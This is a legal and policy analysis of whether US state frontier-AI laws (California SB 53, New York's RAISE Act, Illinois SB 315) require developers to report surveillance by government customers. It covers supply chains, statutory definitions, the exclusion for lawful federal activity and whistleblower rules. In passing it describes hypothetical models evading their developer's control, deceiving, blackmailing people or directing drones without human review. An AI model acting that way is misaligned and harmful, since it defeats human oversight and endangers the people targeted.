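# Transparency duties for frontier AI developers and the use of their models by government customers

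## The supply chain, the duties and a test case

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in US state laws. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the companies that train the most capable models to document how they manage severe risks, and the state laws require them to publish much of that documentation. Public agencies buy access to these models and use them to sort tips, read case files and find people. Whether the developers' duties extend to an agency's use of a model depends on which company or agency owes the duty and what the duty is about.

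Most of the terms come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025. The act, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

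### From developer to agency

Three companies usually handle a model before an agency uses it. The developer trains it. A cloud host runs it on servers that meet government security rules and sells access. An integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a product, connects it to databases and gives officers an interface. The agency that uses the product is the deploying customer. IT Brew's *Palantir AI contract utilizes AWS for government data* (2024) describes an early example, a November 2024 arrangement with Anthropic as developer, Amazon Web Services (AWS) as host and the data-analysis firm Palantir as integrator.

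The host's role is largely to obtain security clearance for the models. In June 2026 Amazon announced that models from OpenAI and Nvidia had been approved under FedRAMP High, a demanding tier of the federal security programme for cloud services, and under the matching Defense Department levels (AWS, *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Agencies can now call those models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. AWS tells agencies on its public-sector blog that a single system can use several model families through one Bedrock interface "with no additional procurement or vendor onboarding". If that is right, an agency or its integrator can replace one developer's model with another's without a new contract that would record the change.

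The integrator can hide the developer entirely. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses a Palantir product, ELITE, to generate leads for enforcement. ELITE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists Palantir as the vendor but describes the AI inside only as "commercially available large language models", without naming the models or the companies that trained them. ICE did disclose in another entry that its résumé-screening tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had warned more generally that such models may power applications without users' knowledge.

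Agencies can also get models by shorter routes. One is to contract directly with the developer. AINews' *OpenAI Expands U.S. Government AI Access via AWS as Defense Adoption Accelerates* reports that OpenAI sells to government both this way and through Amazon. Another is to run a model whose weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are free to download. Palantir offers agencies Nvidia's Nemotron models on this basis, and Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* advertises that customers keep control of their data, the weights and the computers on which the model runs. Once an agency has the weights, the developer need not be involved any further.

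### Four kinds of duty

A demand that AI companies "be transparent about government use" can refer to any of four duties, and the law treats them separately.

The frontier laws mainly require developers to publish an account of how they manage risk. In California, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework (called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute), which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, the statute's term for a short list of mass-casualty or billion-dollar harms. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, often as part of a longer document known as a system card. The items that AGORA's text lists for this report include the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use.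 Those two items come closest to disclosure of customers, but a developer can satisfy them without naming any, by giving a general description of what the model is for and a link to its usage policy, the rules it sets for all customers.

Incident reporting is different because it is required only after something has gone wrong. A frontier developer in California has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the public will see only an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, starting in 2027.

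A duty to disclose who uses a model, and for what, would answer the question most people have about government surveillance. Where such a duty exists in the United States, it falls mainly on government agencies. Federal agencies must compile an inventory of their AI use cases, a requirement that FedScoop traces to a 2020 executive order and a later statute. California does not require developers to name their customers in transparency reports.

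The remaining duty is to refrain from a particular use, and it can come from a statute, a contract or the developer's usage policy. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* recounts how Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance, when the Pentagon wanted them for essentially any lawful purpose. That dispute was about restraint, not disclosure. An agency can list a surveillance tool in its inventory and still use it, and a developer can forbid surveillance without revealing which customers asked for it. The two duties overlap at one point, because California requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, which makes a promise in that framework enforceable. But the promise concerns how the developer handles catastrophic risk and puts no obligation on the customer.

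### Why reading matters when the data already exist

Much of the data that worries critics of AI surveillance is already in government hands or for sale. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two nonprofits that campaign against unchecked surveillance, give examples in a court brief supporting Anthropic, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). ICE and Customs and Border Protection have bought smartphone location data in bulk. ICE has used driver's licence, licence-plate and utility records to profile millions of residents. The FBI and DHS have bought access to a platform that can monitor social media feeds continuously and map a person's contacts.

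An agency can hold more records than its staff can read. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, gives the example of a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands every Arabic dialect. So few such people would exist that the agency would have to save them for its most important targets, which would limit surveillance. A model that handles all the dialects at once removes that limit, leaving only the limits of computing power and storage. In a domestic example from ACLU and CDT, a purchased dataset may trace thousands of phones without naming their owners. AI can match the devices to people faster than an analyst could, and add information about each person from other sources.

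That brief is advocacy, but experiments support the mechanism. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a language model summarise each user's posts. They then removed names, handles and other direct identifiers and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest, at $1 to $4 per profile. A second experiment, closer to what an agency would do with two databases, matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. With only one match in a hundred allowed to be wrong, the researchers' method found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of an older statistical technique.

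Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts in public are easier to find than people who hide, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for the general population. Their explanation, that the model picks up the same clues a skilled investigator would but at a much lower cost, does not depend on the exact rate. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar costs for building profiles from little more than a name and an affiliation. Its agent assembled public traces into profiles that were over 90% accurate, within 10 minutes and for less than $3 each.

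### What ten million files cost to read

A rough calculation shows the change in scale. Suppose an agency holds a file of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, on each of 10 million people. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text and developers bill for it. A person needs around six minutes to read one file, so reading them all would take a million hours, which is a year of full-time work for nearly 500 people.

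A model doing the same reading would process 20 billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 at a round price of $1 per million tokens. Some actual prices are higher and some are lower. The table uses the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and includes the cost of writing a 500-token summary of each person. The last column uses the half-price rate for batch jobs, which suits work that isn't urgent.

| Model | Reading 20 billion tokens | Writing 5 billion tokens | Total | Total at batch rate |
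|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheapest current model) | $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 | $2,250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (most capable of the three) | $160,000 | $200,000 | $360,000 | $180,000 |

These are list prices on the developer's own service, and Amazon sets its own for Bedrock. They also cover only the use of the model. Federal agencies spend millions of dollars on commercial data, according to ACLU and CDT, and an integrator charges for joining databases that use different formats and identifiers. The calculation may also assume files that are far too short. It allows less than one web page per person, based on Anthropic's average of about 2,500 tokens per page. With files fifty times longer, reading alone would cost $4 million on Opus 5.5. Searching for each person online, as in the experiment by Lermen and colleagues,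 would cost $10 million to $40 million at their rate of $1 to $4 per profile.

The harm from errors is the hardest item to estimate. The agent in that experiment misidentified 25 of 338 people. At the same rate, it would misidentify about 740,000 of 10 million people, though an agency's error rate would differ with its data and task. Checking every profile by hand would take most of the million hours the model saved. If the agency accepts the errors to avoid that work, the people whose profiles are wrong bear the consequences.

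### The test case

In this hypothetical case, a federal immigration agency obtains a frontier model from a large frontier developer through a cloud host and an integrator. The integrator's product takes in phone-location records bought from data brokers, licence-plate reads and public social media posts. The model links these records and writes a profile of each of 10 million residents, covering where they live and work, whom they meet and what they say online. In a second version of the case, a city police force obtains the same product through the same chain and profiles the city's residents.

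The two versions differ only in the customer, because several of the rules depend on whether the customer is a federal body. In both, the product does what the agency bought it to do, and nobody steals the model or loses control of it.

The scale is realistic. In May 2026, a senior ICE official told a conference that Palantir's systems in effect put a list of 20 million people on officers' iPhones, according to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*. 404 Media's earlier article *‘ELITE’* described a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a confidence score for their current address. But the invented agency asks more of the model than the documented one does. According to DHS, the language models in ELITE only extract addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants, and officers review the results.

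### Why safety frameworks centre on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Safety frameworks began as voluntary company documents. By June 2025, many leading developers had published one, as Bommasani and colleagues noted. A few months later, California's legislature called the frameworks an industry best practice in the findings of its act, as reproduced in AGORA. It also found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting must become mandatory. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

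The legislature adopted the companies' subject matter along with their format. The frameworks dealt with dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model might be able to do, or help someone do, that would cause a disaster. The findings name three: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The act requires large developers to set thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assess their models against them and apply safeguards based on the results. A company can do most of this in its own laboratory before release, without involving any customer. The expert group that advised the state had also kept its scope narrow. Bommasani and colleagues stated that they would not cover all the ways people can misuse AI.

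Surveillance fits this method badly. The harm in the test case comes from combining a model with purchased data and an agency's power to stop, search or detain, and a developer testing only the model cannot examine the other two. There is also no obvious capability to set a threshold for. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers could reliably block even deliberate unmasking of anonymous users, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which ordinary customers request every day. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, an exploratory study from 2026, found that surveillance had received less empirical scrutiny than other categories of AI harm.

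## Does the law count surveillance as a risk to be reported?

Most of what California requires frontier developers to assess, publish and report concerns catastrophic risk, so whether surveillance counts depends largely on how the law defines that term. The definition, in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code, has four parts. A harm must meet all of them, and the profiling in the test case meets only the one about foreseeability.

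### The definition, part by part

The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. Surveillance meets this part of the definition. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so harm that a customer causes can count. A developer whose model reaches an immigration agency can also foresee profiling, given what DHS and the press have already published about such tools.

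The harm must also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. People under surveillance lose privacy, may stop going to meetings or posting opinions, and may face a wrongful stop or detention. None of that is death, injury or property damage in the ordinary sense. The act does not define "serious injury", so a lawyer has some room to argue that it includes psychological harm or injuries during arrests. Property can also be intangible. If a court accepted personal data as property, a loss of just over $100 each for 10 million people would exceed $1 billion. But nothing in the text that AGORA reproduces suggests that the legislature had privacy in mind.

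The harm must also arise from "a single incident". That wording suits an explosion, a released pathogen or a break-in at a bank. Surveillance does harm gradually, through many searches and officers' decisions, and sixty wrongful detentions in sixty towns over a year are hard to describe as one incident. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, described an earlier, broader definition that covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A long-running profiling programme could plausibly be a course of conduct, but the legislature dropped those words before it passed the bill.

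The remaining part is the hardest to satisfy. The incident must involve the model itself doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

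In the test case, the agency buys its data without hacking anyone, officers decide whom to stop, and the model does what its user wants. The crimes that most resemble abusive surveillance, such as stalking, illegal wiretapping and false imprisonment, are not on the list. The July draft was somewhat wider here too. It covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack, and any serious or violent felony a model could commit with "limited human intervention", though it set the casualty threshold at 100. That draft did not list surveillance either, so the later narrowing did not remove it.

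### Surveillance harms that might qualify

Surveillance is most likely to count as a reportable risk when it leads to violence, but the human role in that violence usually rules it out. Suppose a police force or a militia uses the model's profiles to find and kill 60 members of a minority at a gathering. There are enough deaths in a single incident, but people did the killing, and the model only compiled names and addresses. A prosecutor can charge someone who knowingly supplies addresses to killers as an accomplice to murder, so one could argue that an unsupervised model doing the same is engaged in conduct that would be murder if a human did it. But this requires attributing something like an accomplice's knowledge and intent to the model, and a developer writing a risk assessment would have little reason to do that.

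The definition fits better when the model acts alone. If the model picked victims from the profiles and directed armed drones at them without human review, the harm would probably qualify. An autonomous break-in to collect records might also qualify, as might a campaign in which the model blackmailed people with what it had found, if the losses passed $1 billion. In each case, the harm falls within the definition because of the killing, hacking or blackmail, not the profiling that made it possible.

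### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

The act then excludes three things from catastrophic risk. One is model output that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from another source. A developer might invoke this exclusion for profiles built from public posts, but it fits poorly because the finished profile is not public and the agency had to buy the location records. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, provided that the model did not materially contribute to the harm. That might apply to a tool like ELITE, where DHS says the models only extract addresses. In the test case, however, the model links the records and writes the profiles.

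The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government," both military and civilian. It still covers unlawful federal acts, as well as the acts of states, cities and foreign governments, lawful or not. The wording does not settle whether the exclusion extends to contractors working for federal agencies, or who decides what is lawful. A developer has to assess a model before releasing it, when it cannot know what an agency will do with the model or how a court would rule on that use. In practice, the developer will probably assume that its federal customers obey the law.

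The exclusion currently makes little difference for surveillance. If the legislature deleted those six words, the federal version of the test case would still not meet the requirements on the type of harm, the single incident and the model's conduct, just as the city version does not. In both versions, the developer has no catastrophic risk to assess or report.

The exclusion matters mainly for weapons design and offensive cyber operations, where federal activity could otherwise meet the whole definition. A model that helps a government laboratory design a nuclear warhead is giving expert-level assistance with a nuclear weapon, whether or not the work is lawful. The definition also counts any cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful supervision, so an authorised operation against a foreign power grid could qualify if it did enough damage. The exclusion matters less for lethal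 force, because a lawful killing in war is not murder and would fall outside that part of the definition anyway. It affects intelligence gathering only in marginal cases, such as when a model breaks into foreign networks on its own to collect data.

Under a separate clause, section 5(d), the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. A secrecy term in such a contract could therefore override a duty to publish, even if the subject is not catastrophic risk. The clause mentions only contracts with the developer, so an agency's contract with an integrator would not trigger it.

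### How the exclusion entered the bill

The federal exclusion was added late. The committee's July analysis gives a definition without it, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the text of 2 September, does not mention it. The text of 5 September includes it. By then the Assembly had amended the bill so heavily that the committee had to hear it again on 11 September, as its chair explained in CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day, and the Senate agreed to the amendments on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025).

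The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), written for the September hearing, lists lawful federal activity among several exemptions that legislators added "to address opposition concerns". The list also includes the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not identify who asked for the federal exemption or why, and it warned that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions.

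The opponents' letters do not explain the exclusion either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, in a joint letter quoted at length in the analysis, raised national security only as a reason to keep sensitive information out of disclosures. The act deals with that concern elsewhere, by letting developers redact what they publish. The exclusion goes further than keeping a sensitive assessment from the public, because the developer need not make the assessment at all. Legislators may, reasonably, have wanted to avoid a constitutional fight over a state regulating federal operations, but the analysis mentions no motive.

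### What depends on the definition

Safety frameworks concern catastrophic risk. So do the assessments that a large developer summarises in its transparency reports, and the confidential summaries it sends to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, about risks from its internal use of its models. A developer can leave surveillance out of all these documents and still comply in full. The ban on misleading statements also covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so a company that falsely denied selling its models for mass surveillance would not ordinarily break this law, though it might break others.

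Only some incident reports depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and deception by a model when it materially increases such a risk. It must also report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, if this causes death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough for these last two, and the federal exclusion is irrelevant to them because it only limits the meaning of catastrophic risk. If a developer found out that loss of control over a model in a federal surveillance system had injured someone, it would have to report the incident, but it would not have to report surveillance that worked as the agency intended.

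The act has no built-in process for widening its definition of catastrophic risk. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Would the law protect an employee who reports surveillance?

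An engineer at the developer who wants to report the test case gets little help from the act's own whistleblower rules. Those rules protect only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Government sales staff would not normally qualify, and neither would anyone who works for the cloud host, the integrator or the agency. The July draft protected employees generally, along with some contractors. Legislators later removed the contractors, and the committee pointed out in its September analysis that this leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected.

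The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". These rules define catastrophic risk with the same federal exclusion, but extend the definition to foundation models below the frontier threshold. A report about surveillance alone meets neither condition, though it might meet the first if it also showed that the developer had lied about following its safety framework.

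California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more useful, and the act expressly preserves it. It forbids retaliation against employees who disclose information to certain bodies with reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of law. An engineer could probably rely on it, whatever their job, if they reasonably believed that the agency's profiling was illegal, but could not if they thought it was wrong yet lawful.

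The trade groups argued that existing law already covered AI companies and that it should protect people who report conduct only if the conduct is illegal, so that everyone knows which reports are protected. The expert group that advised the state had leaned toward broader protection because conduct can be dangerous without breaking any law. The legislature adopted the broader protection only for reports of catastrophic risk.

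### The same words in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition, including its exclusion of lawful federal activity. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it largely to match California's language, City & State New York (2025) reported. In promoting the act, she wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". The rewrite became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Section 1420(3)(b)(ii) of the rewritten act contains the federal exclusion (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

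Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled in significant part on the other two laws. The exclusion is in section 5 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical", and a comparison of the statutes confirms this for the harms, the listed conduct and the exclusions. The New York and Illinois acts both take effect on 1 January 2027.

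| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists surveillance as a catastrophic risk | No | No | No |
| Excludes lawful federal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yields to conflicting federal contracts with a developer | Yes | No | No |
| Has its own whistleblower rules | Yes, for covered employees | No | Yes, for covered employees |
| General deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
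| Requires independent audits | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |

Illinois's and New York's laws differ from California's, but not in ways that make surveillance a risk to be reported. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has met its framework and reporting duties, which have the same limits as California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's bill originally protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed those protections in an earlier amendment. New York gives its regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, more discretion than California's has. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that serve the act's purpose. It cannot change the statutory definition, but it might be able to ask for information that the definition does not require.

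The narrow definition helps California cities that want to regulate surveillance. The act overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 only if they specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so it would not override an ordinance about surveillance. Illinois went further and gave the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models. An Illinois city could presumably still set rules for its own police, but would find it harder to impose a disclosure duty on the company that trained the model.

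### Is the definition too narrow?

The committee defended the definition on the basis of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what search engines and other older tools already made possible. The state's expert group had recommended this test. In its September analysis, the committee said that each kind of conduct on the list would once have required expert knowledge. A search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can guide them through making one.

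Surveillance does not clearly fail that test. Unmasking an anonymous writer used to take a skilled investigator, but the agent Lermen and colleagues built did it for a few dollars. The committee's own survey of AI risks includes privacy and quotes AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's warning that those who control powerful systems may use them to "suppress dissent". The analysis does not explain why the definition leaves these harms out.

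A better argument for leaving surveillance out of the definition is that it is hard to measure. Developers, regulators and courts can apply a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a laboratory can test whether a model helps with a pathogen. No comparable number marks the point at which ordinary police work becomes mass surveillance. A legislature could set a threshold for the number of people profiled, but a bank's fraud screening or an advertiser's database might also exceed it. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called the definition "vague and overreaching" even though it omits surveillance. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis, it complained that whistleblowers and regulators could interpret the definition subjectively. A clause on surveillance would have strengthened that complaint.

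The sponsors also needed a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom would sign, and he had vetoed a broader predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the earlier bill's technical mandates. A duty to report on police and immigration customers would probably have brought in new opponents. But Newsom's veto message gives some support to critics of a narrow definition. He faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk environment or involves "critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data". Surveillance by an immigration agency involves all of these. SB 53 still defines its risks mainly by what a model can do and hardly at all by where an agency uses it.

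The omission will probably matter more as time passes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Developers will publish years of assessments on pathogens and hacking, but they will have no duty to produce any on surveillance. A legislature that later wants to regulate surveillance would have to rely on what agencies, journalists and researchers had found.

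Adding surveillance to the definition would achieve less than critics might hope. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency is insufficient even for the risks already on the list. A developer with a duty to assess surveillance would have to publish its approach, its safeguards and a summary of its results, but not the names of the agencies that use its models. If the federal exclusion stayed in place, the developer could also leave lawful federal surveillance out of the assessment. The exclusion makes almost no difference to surveillance today but would become a major obstacle once a state widened the definition.

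## Who owes the duty: developer, cloud host, integrator or agency?

The laws of California, New York and Illinois place almost every duty on frontier developers. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, not by selling, hosting or using one. Widening the definition of catastrophic risk would therefore change what developers have to report without requiring anyone else to report.

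### Training creates the duty, release triggers the report

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "person" that trains a model is a frontier developer only if the computing power it "has used, or intends to use" on the model passes the threshold. Deploying a model, or making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", only sets the deadline for an existing frontier developer to publish its transparency report and doesn't make a company a frontier developer.

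In the test case, only the developer owes a transparency report. It would normally have published the report when it first released the model, perhaps months before the agency bought access. The sale to the agency is a further deployment of the same model, so the developer owes no second report unless it substantially modified the model for the agency. The host, the integrator and the agency owe nothing under these laws because none of them trained the model. The result is the same in the city version.

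According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, license, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers under New York law. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, reads the Illinois law in much the same way in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

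Summaries of California's SB 53 can seem to conflict because they use "deployment" in two senses. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) contrasts the law with those that regulate downstream deployment, meaning use by customers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law's obligations as "deployment-stage", meaning that they apply when the developer releases a model. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor, would have extended further downstream by requiring developers to take steps against misuse by others.

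### Five harder cases

| Case | New frontier developer? | Deployment? | New transparency report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model only for government | Yes, if it was not one already | Yes, on delivery | Yes, with redactions |
| An integrator fine-tunes a developer's model | Probably not | Yes, by the integrator | Probably not |
| An agency adapts downloadable weights | No in New York and Illinois, probably not in California | Only if it shares the result | No in New York and Illinois, probably not in California |
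| A cloud host resells access | No | Yes, by the host | No, with some doubt if the host also trains frontier models |
| A government trains its own model | No in New York and Illinois, unclear in California | Only if it shares the model | No in New York and Illinois, unclear in California if it shares the model |

**Government-only models.** A developer that trains a frontier model for one federal agency and delivers it on a classified network has deployed the model, even without a public release, because it has made the model available to a third party. The developer therefore owes a public report. It can redact the report for national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. In California, a conflicting federal contract could override the duty to report altogether.

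A developer is more likely to adapt a model it already sells, for instance by training it to refuse fewer requests about classified material. It then owes a report only if the new version is "substantially modified", which none of the three laws defines. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide this, so they largely set their own test. Training a model to refuse less may well change its intended uses and the restrictions on it, which the report must describe, but a developer might argue that the model's dangerous capabilities are unchanged.

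Giving someone access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. This exception would cover a government laboratory testing whether a model can give instructions for making a pathogen, but probably not a six-month pilot in which officers work on real cases, even if the agency called it an evaluation.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, so an integrator that fine-tunes a frontier model has, in a sense, trained one. Whether it crosses the computing threshold depends on whether the original training run counts as well. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens would take 6 × 10^20 operations, about one part in 170,000 of the threshold. If the original run also counts, the integrator is over the threshold as soon as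 it starts fine-tuning.

The wording mostly favours counting only the integrator's own computing. In California and New York, the test is how much computing "the person" has used. But all three laws define a frontier model by adding the computing for the original run to that for any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and they don't specify whether the preceding model must be the developer's own. They could therefore be read as counting the original developer's computing too. That reading is slightly easier to support in Illinois, where the General Assembly left out the phrase about what the person has used. It would make a small firm a frontier developer for a modest fine-tuning job, which fits badly with the California Legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies.

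The narrower reading also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated integrator adds 2 × 10^25, the total is over the threshold. But neither company used enough computing power to be a frontier developer, so arguably nobody has to report on the model.

The original developer does not have to report on an integrator's version either, because the integrator deploys it. This is less clear when the integrator supplies the data but the fine-tuning runs on the developer's servers, because the developer has then arguably modified the model and made the new version available to a third party. But developers could hardly publish a report for every customer's fine-tuned model, so most will presumably treat these versions as not substantially modified.

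**Agencies and downloadable weights.** A developer that posts a model's weights online is deploying the model, and its report is due then. What an agency later does with the weights creates no new duty for the developer. The agency could not become a frontier developer in New York or Illinois, however much training it did, because both laws limit "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations. An agency that keeps its adapted model in-house does not deploy it. Sharing the model with a sheriff's office would fit the definition of deployment, but only frontier developers have to report.

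**Governments that train their own models.** The same limit on "person" excludes a government that trains a model from scratch. New York also expressly exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California's act does not define "person", so it is unclear whether the act covers a state agency that trains its own model. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), California's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's false claims law. It relied partly on a presumption that general words in a statute do not cover public bodies if covering them would interfere with their sovereign powers.

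A private contractor that trains a model for a government counts as a "person" under all three laws. It would probably have to issue a report when it delivers the model, although it could argue that the agency "initiated the training" and was never a third party.

**Cloud hosts.** A host deploys models in the statutory sense by making them available to third parties, but this alone does not mean it owes a report. The duty is less clear for hosts such as Amazon and Google, which also train their own models. California requires "a frontier developer" to report when it deploys "a new frontier model", and does not say that the model must be its own. Read literally, a host that qualified as a frontier developer would owe a report on every rival's frontier model it added to its service. The context suggests that the duty does not extend to rivals' models, because a large developer's report must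 summarise assessments under its safety framework, which covers its own models.

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. This wording leaves some uncertainty about whether hosts and integrators are liable, though the penalty is for missing a required filing and only large frontier developers have to file. Either way, the statement does not list customers.

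Incident reporting is the only developer duty that extends to a customer's use of a model. A developer must report a critical safety incident involving its models wherever it happens, but these laws do not require the host, integrator or agency to inform the developer. An agency employee could report the incident directly, because all three states must set up a reporting channel that the public can also use.

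### Internal use means the developer's own use

The regular risk summaries that large developers send the state concern "internal use" of their models. The phrase refers to use inside the developer, not to an agency's use of a model on its own closed network. California's act treats deploying a model and using it "extensively internally" as separate choices for the same company, and a developer has deployed a model once an agency has access to it.

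*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do sensitive work inside the companies that build them, such as AI research or generating training data. One concern is that a faulty or compromised model could corrupt its successors. California's law does not specify what developers should disclose about such use, so Charnock and colleagues propose that they describe the models' tasks, how autonomously the models work and which staff have access. These disclosures would cover developers' own operations but not their customers'.

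The boundary is less clear when a developer runs a model for a customer instead of giving it access. Suppose the developer's staff ran an unreleased model on the immigration agency's data and delivered only the finished profiles. Because the agency could not use the model itself, the developer could argue that it had not deployed the model and owed no transparency report. The developer would have to assess the work as internal use, but only for catastrophic risk, which does not include this kind of profiling.

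### Why a state cannot simply add federal agencies

A state could not close these gaps simply by ordering federal agencies to report. Under the constitutional doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, states may not regulate the federal government's operations without its consent. The doctrine comes from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court barred Maryland from taxing the Second Bank of the United States. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court held that the state could not require a federal mail driver to have a state licence. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), it held that Kentucky could not require federal facilities to get state air-pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly agreed to it. A state law ordering ICE to disclose which models it uses would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

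States have more freedom to regulate the companies that supply the federal government. In the closest precedent, *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court upheld rules that made out-of-state suppliers of liquor to military bases report their shipments to the state and label the bottles. But a state may not single out federal contractors for worse treatment. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down a workers' compensation law that applied only to federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site. A law requiring developers to report all their government customers would therefore be safer than one covering only federal customers. The federal government could still argue that the broader law conflicted with federal secrecy rules.

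The doctrine does not fully explain why California excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The act regulates developers, and the doctrine usually allows a general duty on suppliers.

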